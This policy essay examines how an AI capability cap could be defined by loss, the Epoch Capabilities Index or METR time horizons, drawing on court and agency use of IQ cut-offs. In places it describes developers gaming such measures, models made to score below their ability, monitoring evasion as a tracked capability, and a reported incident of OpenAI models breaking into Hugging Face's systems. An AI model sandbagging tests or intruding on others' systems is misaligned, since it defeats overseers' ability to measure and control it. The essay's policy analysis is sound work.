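OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. A model that reliably predicts what follows "347 × 29 =" must be able to multiply, and one that predicts the next line of a proof must follow the argument. Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor, because a computer can store predictable text in less space. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 takes four.

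Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he considers this urgent because AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

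Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures for the first time. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, equivalent to a drop in perplexity from 2.7 to about 2.2 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He links the successive drops to new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, later models reached expert level in cybersecurity, and the newest have produced results on unsolved mathematical problems.

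Loss avoids several problems of using human tests on machines. It needs no answer key or marker, and the examiner can use text written after the model was trained, which can't have been in its training data. Loss also reflects progress that a compute threshold misses. A METR employee, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), prefers it to counting computation because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

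Comparing models from different companies is harder. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with −ln p adding up to 90. If one company's software cuts the page into 100 tokens and the other's cuts it into 80 longer ones, the first model has a loss of 0.90 per token and the second has a loss of 1.13, which makes it look much weaker. A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, but every company would also have to test on the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

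Even on a single company's scale, it is hard to know in advance which abilities a given number corresponds to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. A legislature that set the limit at 0.75 today would therefore have to guess what a model at 0.76 can do.

It would also be guessing how long the limit would take to matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would take more than two years at the first rate and about four months at the second.

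### Where people would fall on the scale

An IQ score compares a test-taker with a norm group, but OpenAI's perplexity values involve no comparison with people. Someone would therefore have to establish how perplexity relates to human performance before using it to define a limit relative to people.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how well people predict text. He had them guess unfamiliar passages one letter at a time, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty per letter. The upper figure is 0.90 in the natural logarithms that OpenAI uses. Its near-exact match with the loss of GPT-4o is a coincidence, because OpenAI measures loss per token of computer code rather than per letter of English prose. At four letters to a token, 0.90 per letter is 3.6 per token.

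*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) tested people and models on the same kind of text, by counting correct guesses and by estimating perplexity. People did worse on both measures than even a small version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. A law that forbade AI from predicting text better than people do would therefore have banned systems that could barely write a coherent page.

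Those same people could presumably plan a holiday or hold down a job, which the small model could not. A language model practises predicting tokens throughout pretraining, while people almost never do, so the same loss corresponds to very different abilities in the two, which is a clear failure of measurement invariance. To relate a loss to human ability, officials would have to find out what models at that loss can do and then compare that with what people can do. That comparison would require the exams and work samples that perplexity was supposed to replace.

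### Kaplan's reply and a cap on loss

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

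The most serious is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on a general index of capability, and Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Suppose a rule had banned any model with a loss below 0.90:

| Model | Loss | Capability index | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
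| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Banned |

The losses of the first three models all lie between 0.902 and 0.904, so they would have stayed legal by 0.002 to 0.004. The rule would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed two models that scored higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, so any limit on loss alone that banned the stronger o3 would also have banned GPT-4.5.

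According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, which would explain the matching losses. If so, the three models differ by 22 index points almost entirely because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

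Kaplan concludes that loss puts a lower bound on what a model can do, but not the upper bound that a cap would need. Low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, so a ban based on it will seldom cover a weak system. But the ban could miss a strong model with high loss, because later training may have made the model far more capable than its loss suggests.

The second drawback is that developers could easily raise the number. Changes to training can worsen a model's loss without making it less useful, and the company would give up almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). For example, a developer with a model at 0.80 could get back to 0.90 by making the model badly wrong about one token in every hundred. Adding 10 to the loss on each of those tokens and leaving the other 99 alone would raise the average by 0.10. A token that the model had given a probability of one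 half would now get about 1 in 44,000. A user might never notice if the token was, say, an unusual way of ending a line of code. An inspector who looked at individual tokens would probably notice such a large change, though a developer could spread the added loss over more tokens.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining, meant to allow more time for safety, could push companies towards a riskier kind of training. A company that has reached the limit can still spend as much as it likes on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

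Pachocki has a partial answer, since he proposed perplexity "and other measurements". Faisal notes that Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty of comparing companies and the gains that loss doesn't measure. Pretraining also matters more now than when OpenAI released o3. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, but its pretraining has improved greatly since GPT-5.3. So a limit on loss might restrain OpenAI today, even though it would have done little in 2024.

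How much it would restrain anyone is something Ivanov tried to estimate. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well the pretrained model behind each one predicted new text. A simple equation then fitted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index closely (R² = 0.90):

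index = a + b × loss + 6.9 × years

Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52 percent as fast (interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Two years under such a cap would add 13.8 points, roughly what the best downloadable models gain in one year without it.

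Even halving may be optimistic. GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, and OpenAI released them only 11 months apart. Part of that jump came from the arrival of reasoning models, a gain that may not be repeated, and Kaplan's scores come from a different version of the index. But Ivanov's models come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap they would put that effort into everything else, and Ivanov doubts that the estimate would still hold. Ivanov's work is better evidence on the narrower question of whether OpenAI's curve makes recent models look better than they are. Critics had suggested that it does because it uses code, which companies now emphasise in training, but Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and miscellaneous text.

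Kaplan doesn't want a return to compute thresholds either. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some of them far fewer, so a threshold at that level would have missed most of them. He proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. To measure overall capability, he suggests an index like the one in the table.

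### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index can rank models even though hardly any of them have been tested on every benchmark. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory to place models and benchmarks on a common scale. The Rasch formula that researchers used to compare exam questions is the simplest version of that theory. Applied to whole benchmarks, it gives an expected score of 50 percent when a model's ability θ equals the benchmark's difficulty β, 73 percent when θ is one unit higher than β, and 88 percent when it is two units higher.

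Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark, model B has taken only a hard one, and both scored 73 percent. Their scores can't be compared directly, but a third model, C, has taken both benchmarks and scored 88 percent on the easy one and 50 percent on the hard one. C is therefore two units above the easy benchmark and level with the hard one, so the hard benchmark is two units more difficult. Since A and B got the same score, B must be two units more able than A. The real index applies this method to hundreds of models at once and uses the values that best fit all the results.

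A single exam makes a poor limit because it stops separating models once they score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI can avoid this by adding a harder benchmark and linking it to the old ones through models that have taken both. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, on which the best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Further progress is nearly impossible because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A perfect system would score about 93.5 percent, which the formula would convert to an ability only 2.7 units above the test's difficulty.

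However, no score on the index marks human performance. Adding 50 to every θ and every β leaves the expected scores unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. The size of a point is also a convention. A score of 150 means only that a model does better than one at 140 and worse than one at 160.

Researchers could put people on the scale by having them take the benchmarks. They would then face a problem that Zeinfeld and colleagues found in school chemistry, where students and chatbots with similar total scores answered very different questions correctly. The formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty, which applies to both people and models. If a programming benchmark is hard for people but easy for models, and a visual benchmark is easy for people but hard for models, the position of "the average adult" will depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

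A cap could forbid any system that scores above a fixed number, such as 155, without reference to a human level, but the scores themselves are uncertain. A table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so that interval covers about five months of progress. If officials waited until the whole interval was above 155, they would be acting on models well past the limit.

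Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method to make its own version of the index, adding hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal data with the public data, so *Epoch AI* warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Kaplan's 149 for o3 is on Anthropic's version. A statute would have to specify the benchmarks and what happens when Epoch AI adds new ones and recalculates, since that can change the scores of models already on sale.

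### METR's time horizon

Of the scales in this debate, the time horizon has the clearest connection to people. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives each task to skilled people, records how long they take, and then has the model try the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. One way to write the curve is

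P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time people need, h is the time horizon, and k is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For an invented model with a horizon of eight hours and k equal to 1, the curve gives:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 95% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
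| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% |

The 50% success threshold is a convention, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to keep it. An employer who needs reliable work might describe this model as able to do 25-minute jobs. An official worried about cyberattacks, where one success in ten attempts may be enough, could reasonably describe it as able to do 72-hour jobs.

METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates that horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, models would take about a year to reach a cap set at ten times the current best.

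Hours are easier to understand than units of loss, but they don't mark a human level either. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 27 hours, or more than three working days, not to how long the model works. It also doesn't make the model equal to a person who could do those tasks, because that person might also be able to complete a two-year project. A legislature that wanted to stop AI "at the human level" would still have to pick a number of hours, and METR's method doesn't provide one.

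The number also depends on who does the tasks. In its earlier work on time horizons, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as its maintainers did. If the same ratio held for the new tasks, 27 hours for a contractor would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours for a maintainer. A developer facing a cap of 20 hours would therefore want maintainers as its norm group.

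The choice of tasks matters even more. A model can translate a novel within an hour, while a human translator may need months. Counting the blocks in a picture takes a person a few seconds, but most models failed at it in early 2026. Adding tasks like translation would greatly lengthen the horizon, and adding tasks like block counting would make the curve fit badly. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that even METR's tasks vary in more than length. The short ones, such as a web search, tend to be easy, while the long ones also require specialist knowledge and harder problem-solving. A rising horizon may then partly reflect a model's growing knowledge of machine learning, and a cap would restrict that knowledge along with the ability to work on something for days.

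METR warns in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so testers need longer tasks to find ones that the models fail. Having three people attempt each of 20 tasks that take 100 hours would use 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and by then the horizon would have doubled ten times. Long projects also seldom have one checkable answer. Someone has to judge whether a month's research was any good, and judges will disagree, as examiners do when they mark essays.

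If a model solves nearly every task available, the curve shows only that its horizon is longer than the tasks, but a cap requires a way to show that a system is below the limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies' own safety policies also depend on such upper bounds, and suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. This would remove the test's ceiling, but the results could no longer be tied to human working time, since nobody knows how long a person would need for an unsolved problem.

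The scales also give different dates for when AI progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 percent that October. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then began falling seven times faster in early 2026. If regulators had used powers like those in the draft SAFE AI Act to limit how fast capabilities grow, a limit based on the index or the time horizon could have slowed OpenAI in 2024, while one based on loss would probably not have affected the company until 2026.

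## How courts and agencies have used test cut-offs on people

Whichever scale a legislature used to cap AI capability, officials would have to compare an uncertain score with a fixed number and act on the result. American courts and agencies have done this to people for decades, using test scores to decide whom a state may execute, whom a police force will interview, who may join the army and which children go into special classes.

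### The IQ line in death-penalty cases

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court barred states from executing people with intellectual disability. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court left the states to decide who qualifies, but referred to a medical definition with three parts: well below average intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with everyday skills such as communication and self-care, and the presence of these problems before age 18. Alabama and other states set the cut-off for the first part at an IQ of 70 or below. An IQ of 70 is as far below the average as 130 is above it, so the same arithmetic applies to a cap at 130.

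Florida's courts would not hear other evidence of intellectual disability unless a prisoner had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because it ignored measurement error and the other evidence experts would consider. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," the Court wrote. Judges now have to treat each score as a range, and if the range reaches 70, they can't reject the claim on that score alone.

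The Court didn't specify how wide the range should be. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) show how much that can matter. In 2017 an expert for Alabama tested a prisoner named Joseph Clifton Smith, who scored 74. The 95 percent range around that score, 70 to 79, reaches the cut-off of 70, but the 90 percent range, 71 to 78, doesn't. Anyone drafting a cap on AI capability would therefore have to name a confidence level as well as a test.

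They would also have to specify in the statute what evidence of poor effort lets officials set aside a suspiciously low score. Texas judges had disregarded the bottom of the range around another prisoner's score of 74, partly because he may have been depressed and had a strong motive to do badly. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court held that such personal factors cannot narrow the range. A developer under a cap would also benefit from a low score, so *Moore* would be a poor model. The decision wouldn't bind AI regulators anyway, because the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment doesn't protect software.

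The Court gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt because an execution can't be undone. A company that can't release a model loses money, but it can change the model and apply again, so a legislature could reasonably resolve doubts against the company. But prison sentences like those in the Sanders–Casar bill require a prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator might therefore refuse to allow the release of a model once its score reaches the bottom of the error band around the cap, while a prosecutor might need a score above the top of the band.

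### Several scores for one person

By 2017 Smith had taken five IQ tests over about 35 years, scoring 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All five scores were above 70, but the 72 had a standard error of 3 points, so his true score could have been 69. A federal trial judge called the case close, considered how Smith had coped with school and daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should weigh several scores together. After hearing argument, it dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without a ruling, so the decision in Smith's favour stands.

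Justice Sonia Sotomayor supported the dismissal. She pointed out that both sides agreed there was no single correct formula, and that no expert who testified had combined the scores by any method Alabama now proposed. Justice Samuel Alito dissented and described three acceptable methods: a composite score, the median, and an expert's judgement about where the scores cluster. Alabama also suggested the average and the highest score.

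The methods can disagree, and the composite is the least intuitive. Doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one, unless the tests always agree, so a composite usually lies further from 100 than the average does. If every test has a standard deviation of 15, the usual formula is

composite = 100 + Σ(xᵢ − 100) / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

where xᵢ is each score, n is the number of tests and r is the average correlation between them. The table applies several methods to Smith's scores and to an imaginary model whose scores are equally far above 100. The two values of r are invented.

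| Method | Smith (75, 74, 72, 78, 74) | Model (125, 126, 128, 122, 126) |
|---|---|---|
| Score furthest from 100, moved 3 points further | 69 | 131 |
| Composite, r = 0.6 | 69.2 | 130.8 |
| Composite, r = 0.9 | 73.5 | 126.5 |
| Average | 74.6 | 125.4 |
| Median | 74 | 126 |
| Score nearest to 100 | 78 | 122 |

All of the model's scores are below 130, but two of the six methods would put it over a cap of 130. A statute that specified a composite would also have to specify the correlation r and whether it comes from people or from models, since the two can differ.

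Courts must also decide which scores to count. The prisoner in *Moore* averaged 70.66 across six scores, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Texas appeals court rejected five of his seven tests as unreliable and kept only a 74 and a 78, which average 76.

Alito argues that a person's higher scores are usually more accurate, because anxiety, lack of sleep and faking all lower a score and nothing raises it above the person's ability. AAIDD, a professional association for intellectual disability, told the Court that when all of someone's scores are far from 100, the true score may be even further away. Alito's argument is partly right for AI models, since a developer can make a model score below its ability. But contamination can also raise a model's score well above its ability, so a rule that always used the highest score would ban some weak systems.

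A regulator would have far more scores than Smith's judges did, because a model can take the same test thousands of times in a day. But repetition doesn't solve the problem the Court noted in *Hall*, that a flawed test, or one given in a consistently flawed way, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly. Smith was also the same person at every test, whereas a developer can alter a model between tests, so the statute would have to let officials combine only results from the same weights, software and settings.

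For now, states decide how to treat several scores, and their approaches differ (Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School, 2026). A month after dismissing Smith's case, the Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four scores. Experts for both the defence and the state had found him ineligible for execution, according to *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026). If states passed AI caps and likewise left their courts to choose how to treat several scores, a model could be legal in Alabama and illegal in Texas on identical scores.

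### Outdated norms

The Flynn effect, the long rise in people's performance on IQ tests, causes a different kind of error because it pushes scores in one direction. Suppose a publisher's norm group averaged 50 raw points, with a standard deviation of 8, and that 20 years later people of the same age average 53. Someone who gets 37 points is two standard deviations below today's average, for an IQ of 70. Scored against the old norm group, the same person gets an IQ of nearly 76. In a death-penalty case, that difference could deprive a prisoner of the protection of *Atkins*.

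Defence lawyers therefore ask judges to subtract about 0.3 points for every year between the test's norming and the day the prisoner took it. Courts have disagreed about this adjustment. In *Walker v. True* (2005), a federal appeals court sent a Virginia case back to a trial judge who had not considered the Flynn effect. Kentucky's highest court refused to adjust scores in *Bowling v. Commonwealth* the same year, because the state's statute set the cut-off at 70 and did not provide for adjustment. Another federal appeals court decided in *Hooks v. Workman* (2012) that *Atkins* does not require the correction. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

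The size of the correction is also uncertain. A score of 74 on a test whose norms are 15 years old falls to 69.5 at the traditional rate of 3 points a decade, but only to 72.2 at the 1.2 points a decade that Winter and colleagues found between the last two editions of the Wechsler adult scale. Both rates are averages, so they don't show how much old norms have raised a particular person's score.

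Old norms would raise a model's IQ score too, so developers would ask for a downward correction. If a model scored 133 on norms set 15 years earlier, its developer could claim a corrected score of 128.5, which is below a cap of 130. The Kentucky decision suggests that a court may refuse any adjustment that the legislature didn't write into the statute. Drafters could avoid the dispute by fixing the year of the norm group and ruling out corrections, or by requiring norms set within the past, say, five years.

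### A police applicant who scored too high

Nearly all legal cut-offs on ability tests are minimums, but the city of New London, Connecticut, once used a maximum. Robert Jordan, a 46-year-old college graduate, applied to become a police officer there. In March 1996 he and 500 other applicants took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a short test of mental ability, and he scored 33. The city interviewed only applicants who scored from 20 to 27. ABC News' *Court OKs Barring High IQs for Cops* equates his score with an IQ of 125, and the average police score of 21 to 22 with an IQ of 104. By linear interpolation, the city's upper limit corresponds to an IQ of about 114.

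Jordan first suspected age discrimination. When he complained to a state commission, the city replied that it had excluded him because of his score. The city feared that very able officers would get bored and leave soon after it had paid to train them. Jordan sued, and the Los Angeles Times' *PD Not Keen to Hire Owners of of High IQs* reports his claim that a city official told him the city didn't like hiring people with "too high an IQ".

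The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for the city in *Jordan v. City of New London* (2000). It reasoned that nobody has a fundamental right to be a police officer and that high scorers are not a group with special constitutional protection, so the city needed only a rational basis for treating them differently. The warning in the test's manual that overqualified employees may grow bored and quit was enough. Jordan had evidence that high scorers are not in fact less satisfied, but it made no difference because a rational policy did not also have to be correct.

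This reasoning would help a legislature that wanted to cap AI. If a court applied the same standard, a developer couldn't defeat the law just by showing that high-scoring systems are no more dangerous than others. Drafters would still be wise to put their reason and evidence on record, as the city could by citing the manual. But the decision has limited weight because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit issued it as a summary order, which doesn't set precedent. A developer might also get stricter review by arguing that the cap restricts speech, an argument that wasn't available to Jordan.

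The exact limit in New London was somewhat arbitrary. The test manual suggested a minimum of 22 for patrol officers and an acceptable range from two points below that to six points above (20 to 28). Another publication from the same company recommended roughly 18 to 30. An applicant who scored 28 would have been acceptable under both recommendations but not to the city. Jordan's 33 was above all three limits, so the judges didn't have to decide how to treat someone one point over. Companies under a cap would have a strong incentive to build models that score close to it, so a regulator would often have to decide such cases.

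A published cap would also be easier for AI developers to evade than the city's cut-off was for Jordan. Developers would know in advance what score to stay under, but Jordan learned why he had been excluded only months after the test, when he could no longer lower his score. A cap would also keep a system off the whole market, while the city excluded Jordan from only one police job.

### Faulty norms in the US military

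The police test's maker had at least tied its scores to a stable scale, but the US armed forces used an incorrect scale for almost five years. On 1 January 1976, all the services began using the same entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB). It gives each applicant a percentile, which places them in a category. Category IV, near the bottom, covers the 10th to the 30th percentiles.

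The ASVAB Working Group's *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) 1974-1980* (1980) describes how the Defense Department rushed the test into use. The department originally wanted it in use by September 1975. In November 1974, a Navy admiral warned that there was "no reasonable possibility" of checking by then whether the test predicted success in military training. The department delayed the start by only four months, and the services adopted the test without that check.

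The norming was rushed too. Publishers of earlier entrance tests had compared applicants with the men serving at the end of 1944. For the new test, researchers matched scores to the services' own recent tests, so any error in those tests could carry over. In October 1975 they tested about 1,500 people on each version, but kept only 460 to 610 per version to get equal numbers at every level of ability.

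By April 1976 the working group had noticed that unusually many recruits were scoring in the top categories. It suspected that either applicants had seen the questions or the norms were wrong. In May it decided that the top of the scale needed correcting. The worst error was at the lower end, where it affected who could enlist, but the Air Force thought that end looked right.

CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery* describes how drill instructors found the latest recruits slow, even though their scores suggested they were the brightest ever. General Robert Barrow, who commanded recruit training, took the problem to CNA, a research organisation that advises the military. The analyst Bill Sims found that low scorers were getting results 15 to 17 percentile points too high, so someone who belonged at the 15th percentile would have appeared at the 30th to 32nd, at or just above the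 top of Category IV. Sims also found that some recruiters were coaching applicants.

Pentagon officials doubted that the test could be so wrong and ordered studies from outside testing companies, which confirmed the error. By then the services had recruited about 360,000 people whose scores should have made them ineligible. The corrected test came into use in October 1980. *Screening for Service* (Eitelberg, Laurence and colleagues, 1984) reports that about 12,000 young people took the ASVAB that same year, in the first study to give such a test to a nationally representative sample.

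Congress responded by allowing no more than 20 percent of recruits to come from Category IV and requiring those recruits to have a high-school diploma, as CNA recounts elsewhere. Later Pentagon guidance lowered the limit to 4 percent. But a correct scale doesn't guarantee compliance. 19FortyFive reports that the Pentagon's Inspector General has since found the Army and Navy over the legal limit.

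The instructors caught the mistake by watching people work. Retesting the recruits would not have exposed it, because a faulty conversion table adds the same points every time. An AI cap would need a similar outside check, such as a duty to investigate when a model under the limit does things its score makes unlikely. Drafters should also delay the cap until someone independent has verified the norms, even if that means missing a political deadline.

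Inflated scores let too many people past the military's minimum, but under a cap on AI capability they would get harmless systems banned. A cap would let dangerous systems through if the norms made scores too low. The working group's history mentions that many men tried to score badly during the draft to avoid service, whereas volunteers try to do well. A similar mismatch could make AI scores too low if officials set the scale using models trained to do their best and then tested models whose developers wanted a low score.

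If a regulator made the same mistake with AI, it could apply a corrected table to a model's saved answers in minutes, whereas the military couldn't undo 360,000 enlistments. But if a model had passed under the faulty table and anyone could download its weights, the regulator couldn't recall all the copies. The statute would have to specify what happens to systems released lawfully under the old table.

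### IQ tests and special classes in California

A test with accurate norms can still be unsuitable for the decision officials base on it. California schools used IQ tests to place children in separate classes for the "educable mentally retarded", and a disproportionate number of the children placed there were Black. A lawsuit on behalf of Black children began in November 1971, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Larry P. v. Riles*.

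The children won eight years later, in *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979). Judge Robert Peckham of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the tests were racially and culturally biased, and that nobody had validated them for "essentially permanent placements" of Black children. An appeals court upheld the restriction in 1984. According to PastPaperHero's study guide *Larry P. v. Riles*, the appeals court relied on federal statutes and rejected the constitutional claim for lack of proof that the state had meant to discriminate.

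Donald Bersoff, counsel for the American Psychological Association, told Education Week (1984) that this was the first case in which courts had examined the validity of individual intelligence tests for minority students. He said the courts had read federal regulations to require that a test be validated for each specific use. Under that reading, the state needed evidence that IQ scores justified this placement for these children, not just that the scores predicted something about children in general.

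Researchers who object to comparing models with people on human tests ask for something similar. California could not assume that a score meant the same for Black and white children, and a regulator has even less reason to assume that it means the same for a child and a language model. But a developer couldn't rely on the ruling, because the children won under federal laws that protected them and required valid tests. Jordan had only the Constitution's general guarantee of equal treatment, and the city didn't have to prove that its test worked. A developer would be in Jordan's position unless the drafters wrote a validation requirement into the cap. They would then have to name the cap's purpose, such as preventing cyberattacks, and require evidence that scores predict that danger in AI systems.

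Restricting a test can also harm people, as the later history of the case shows. In 1986 Peckham extended the ban to the testing of Black children referred for any kind of special education. Education Week (1994) reports that some Black parents who wanted their children to have access to IQ tests challenged the order. Peckham reversed the extension in 1992 because he had not adequately considered such parents' interests, and an appeals court agreed in 1994. California's education department said that its own ban was still in force. Under an AI cap, the overlooked parties might be a hospital and its patients, who could lose a useful system in a dispute between the system's developer and the government. Drafters could give such parties a right to be heard.

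The law protects schoolchildren from a wrong score for their own sake, but with a model, a court would consider only the interests of the developer and of the people who use or fear the system. A school placement in California could shape a whole childhood, whereas a developer can retrain a rejected model and resubmit it within weeks. The statute would therefore have to specify how much a model must change to count as a new system and how often its developer may resubmit.

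## Enforcing a cap on a test score

The officials who applied cut-offs to prisoners, police applicants and recruits at least knew who had taken the test. With AI they would have to decide that as well. Suppose a legislature passes this clause:

*No person shall deploy an AI system that scores above 130 on an approved test.*

A company has just trained a new model, and an inspector has to find out whether releasing it would be legal.

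### What counts as the system

Customers rarely use a model on its own. The developer adds software that lets it search the web, run code or keep notes, and sets how long it reasons before answering. Changing such settings raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the same puzzle games from 17.5 to 99.9 percent. If the statute refers only to an "AI system", a developer can submit a much weaker configuration for testing than the one it sells.

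The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when officials decide whether a model poses "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for dangers on the scale of the whole EU market. A cap on a test score would have to be more exact about tools and other test conditions. It could require testing at the highest reasoning setting, with every tool the developer sells with the model and up to $50 of computing per question. But if the price of computing halves every year, $50 will buy four times as much reasoning after two years, and the same model could then score above 130.

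Customers can also run many copies of a model as a team. If one copy scores 125, below the cap, but the team scores 135, above it, the developer has obeyed the clause but the customer has broken it, probably without knowing. A fairer rule would make the developer test a standard team before release and punish customers only if they knew they were over the limit.

### One attempt or many

The clause doesn't specify how many times the model takes the test either. Suppose the test has 40 questions, on which people average 20 right answers with a standard deviation of 6. Each question is then worth 2.5 IQ points, and a score of 130 takes 32 right answers. A model always gets 10 of the questions right, has an even chance on another 20, and has a 5 percent chance on the last 10. If it takes the test ten times, these are the results to expect:

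| How the examiner uses the ten sittings | Right answers | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sitting | 16.9 | 92 |
| Average | 20.5 | 101 |
| Highest sitting | 24.1 | 110 |
| A question counts if any sitting got it right | 34.0 | 135 |

The appropriate row depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. Someone who asks for legal advice can't pick the one good answer out of ten, so the average is a fair measure. A hacker who tries ten ways into a computer network sees at once which ones worked. A cap meant to prevent cyberattacks should therefore use the last row, even though it would ban a model whose score in any one sitting looks ordinary.

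### Testing a model that already exists

Nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and by the time the inspector has a score, the developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks. Whether that use is legal depends on the definition of "deploy". California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines it as making a model available to a third party, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If courts read the model clause the same way, a company could use a system with an IQ of 180 in-house indefinitely.

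AI models used only in-house can do harm outside the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Andrš argues that companies can't assume the EU's AI Act exempts such models. California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state a summary, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

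The legislature could replace "deploy" with "develop or possess", as the Sanders–Casar bill does. But then a developer would break the law as soon as training took the model past 130, before anyone could measure its score. A fairer version would require tests at intervals during training and protect a developer who finds a score above 130, stops training, secures the weights and reports the result within, say, three days. Early tests may be falsely reassuring, because reinforcement learning comes late in training and can raise the score a great deal.

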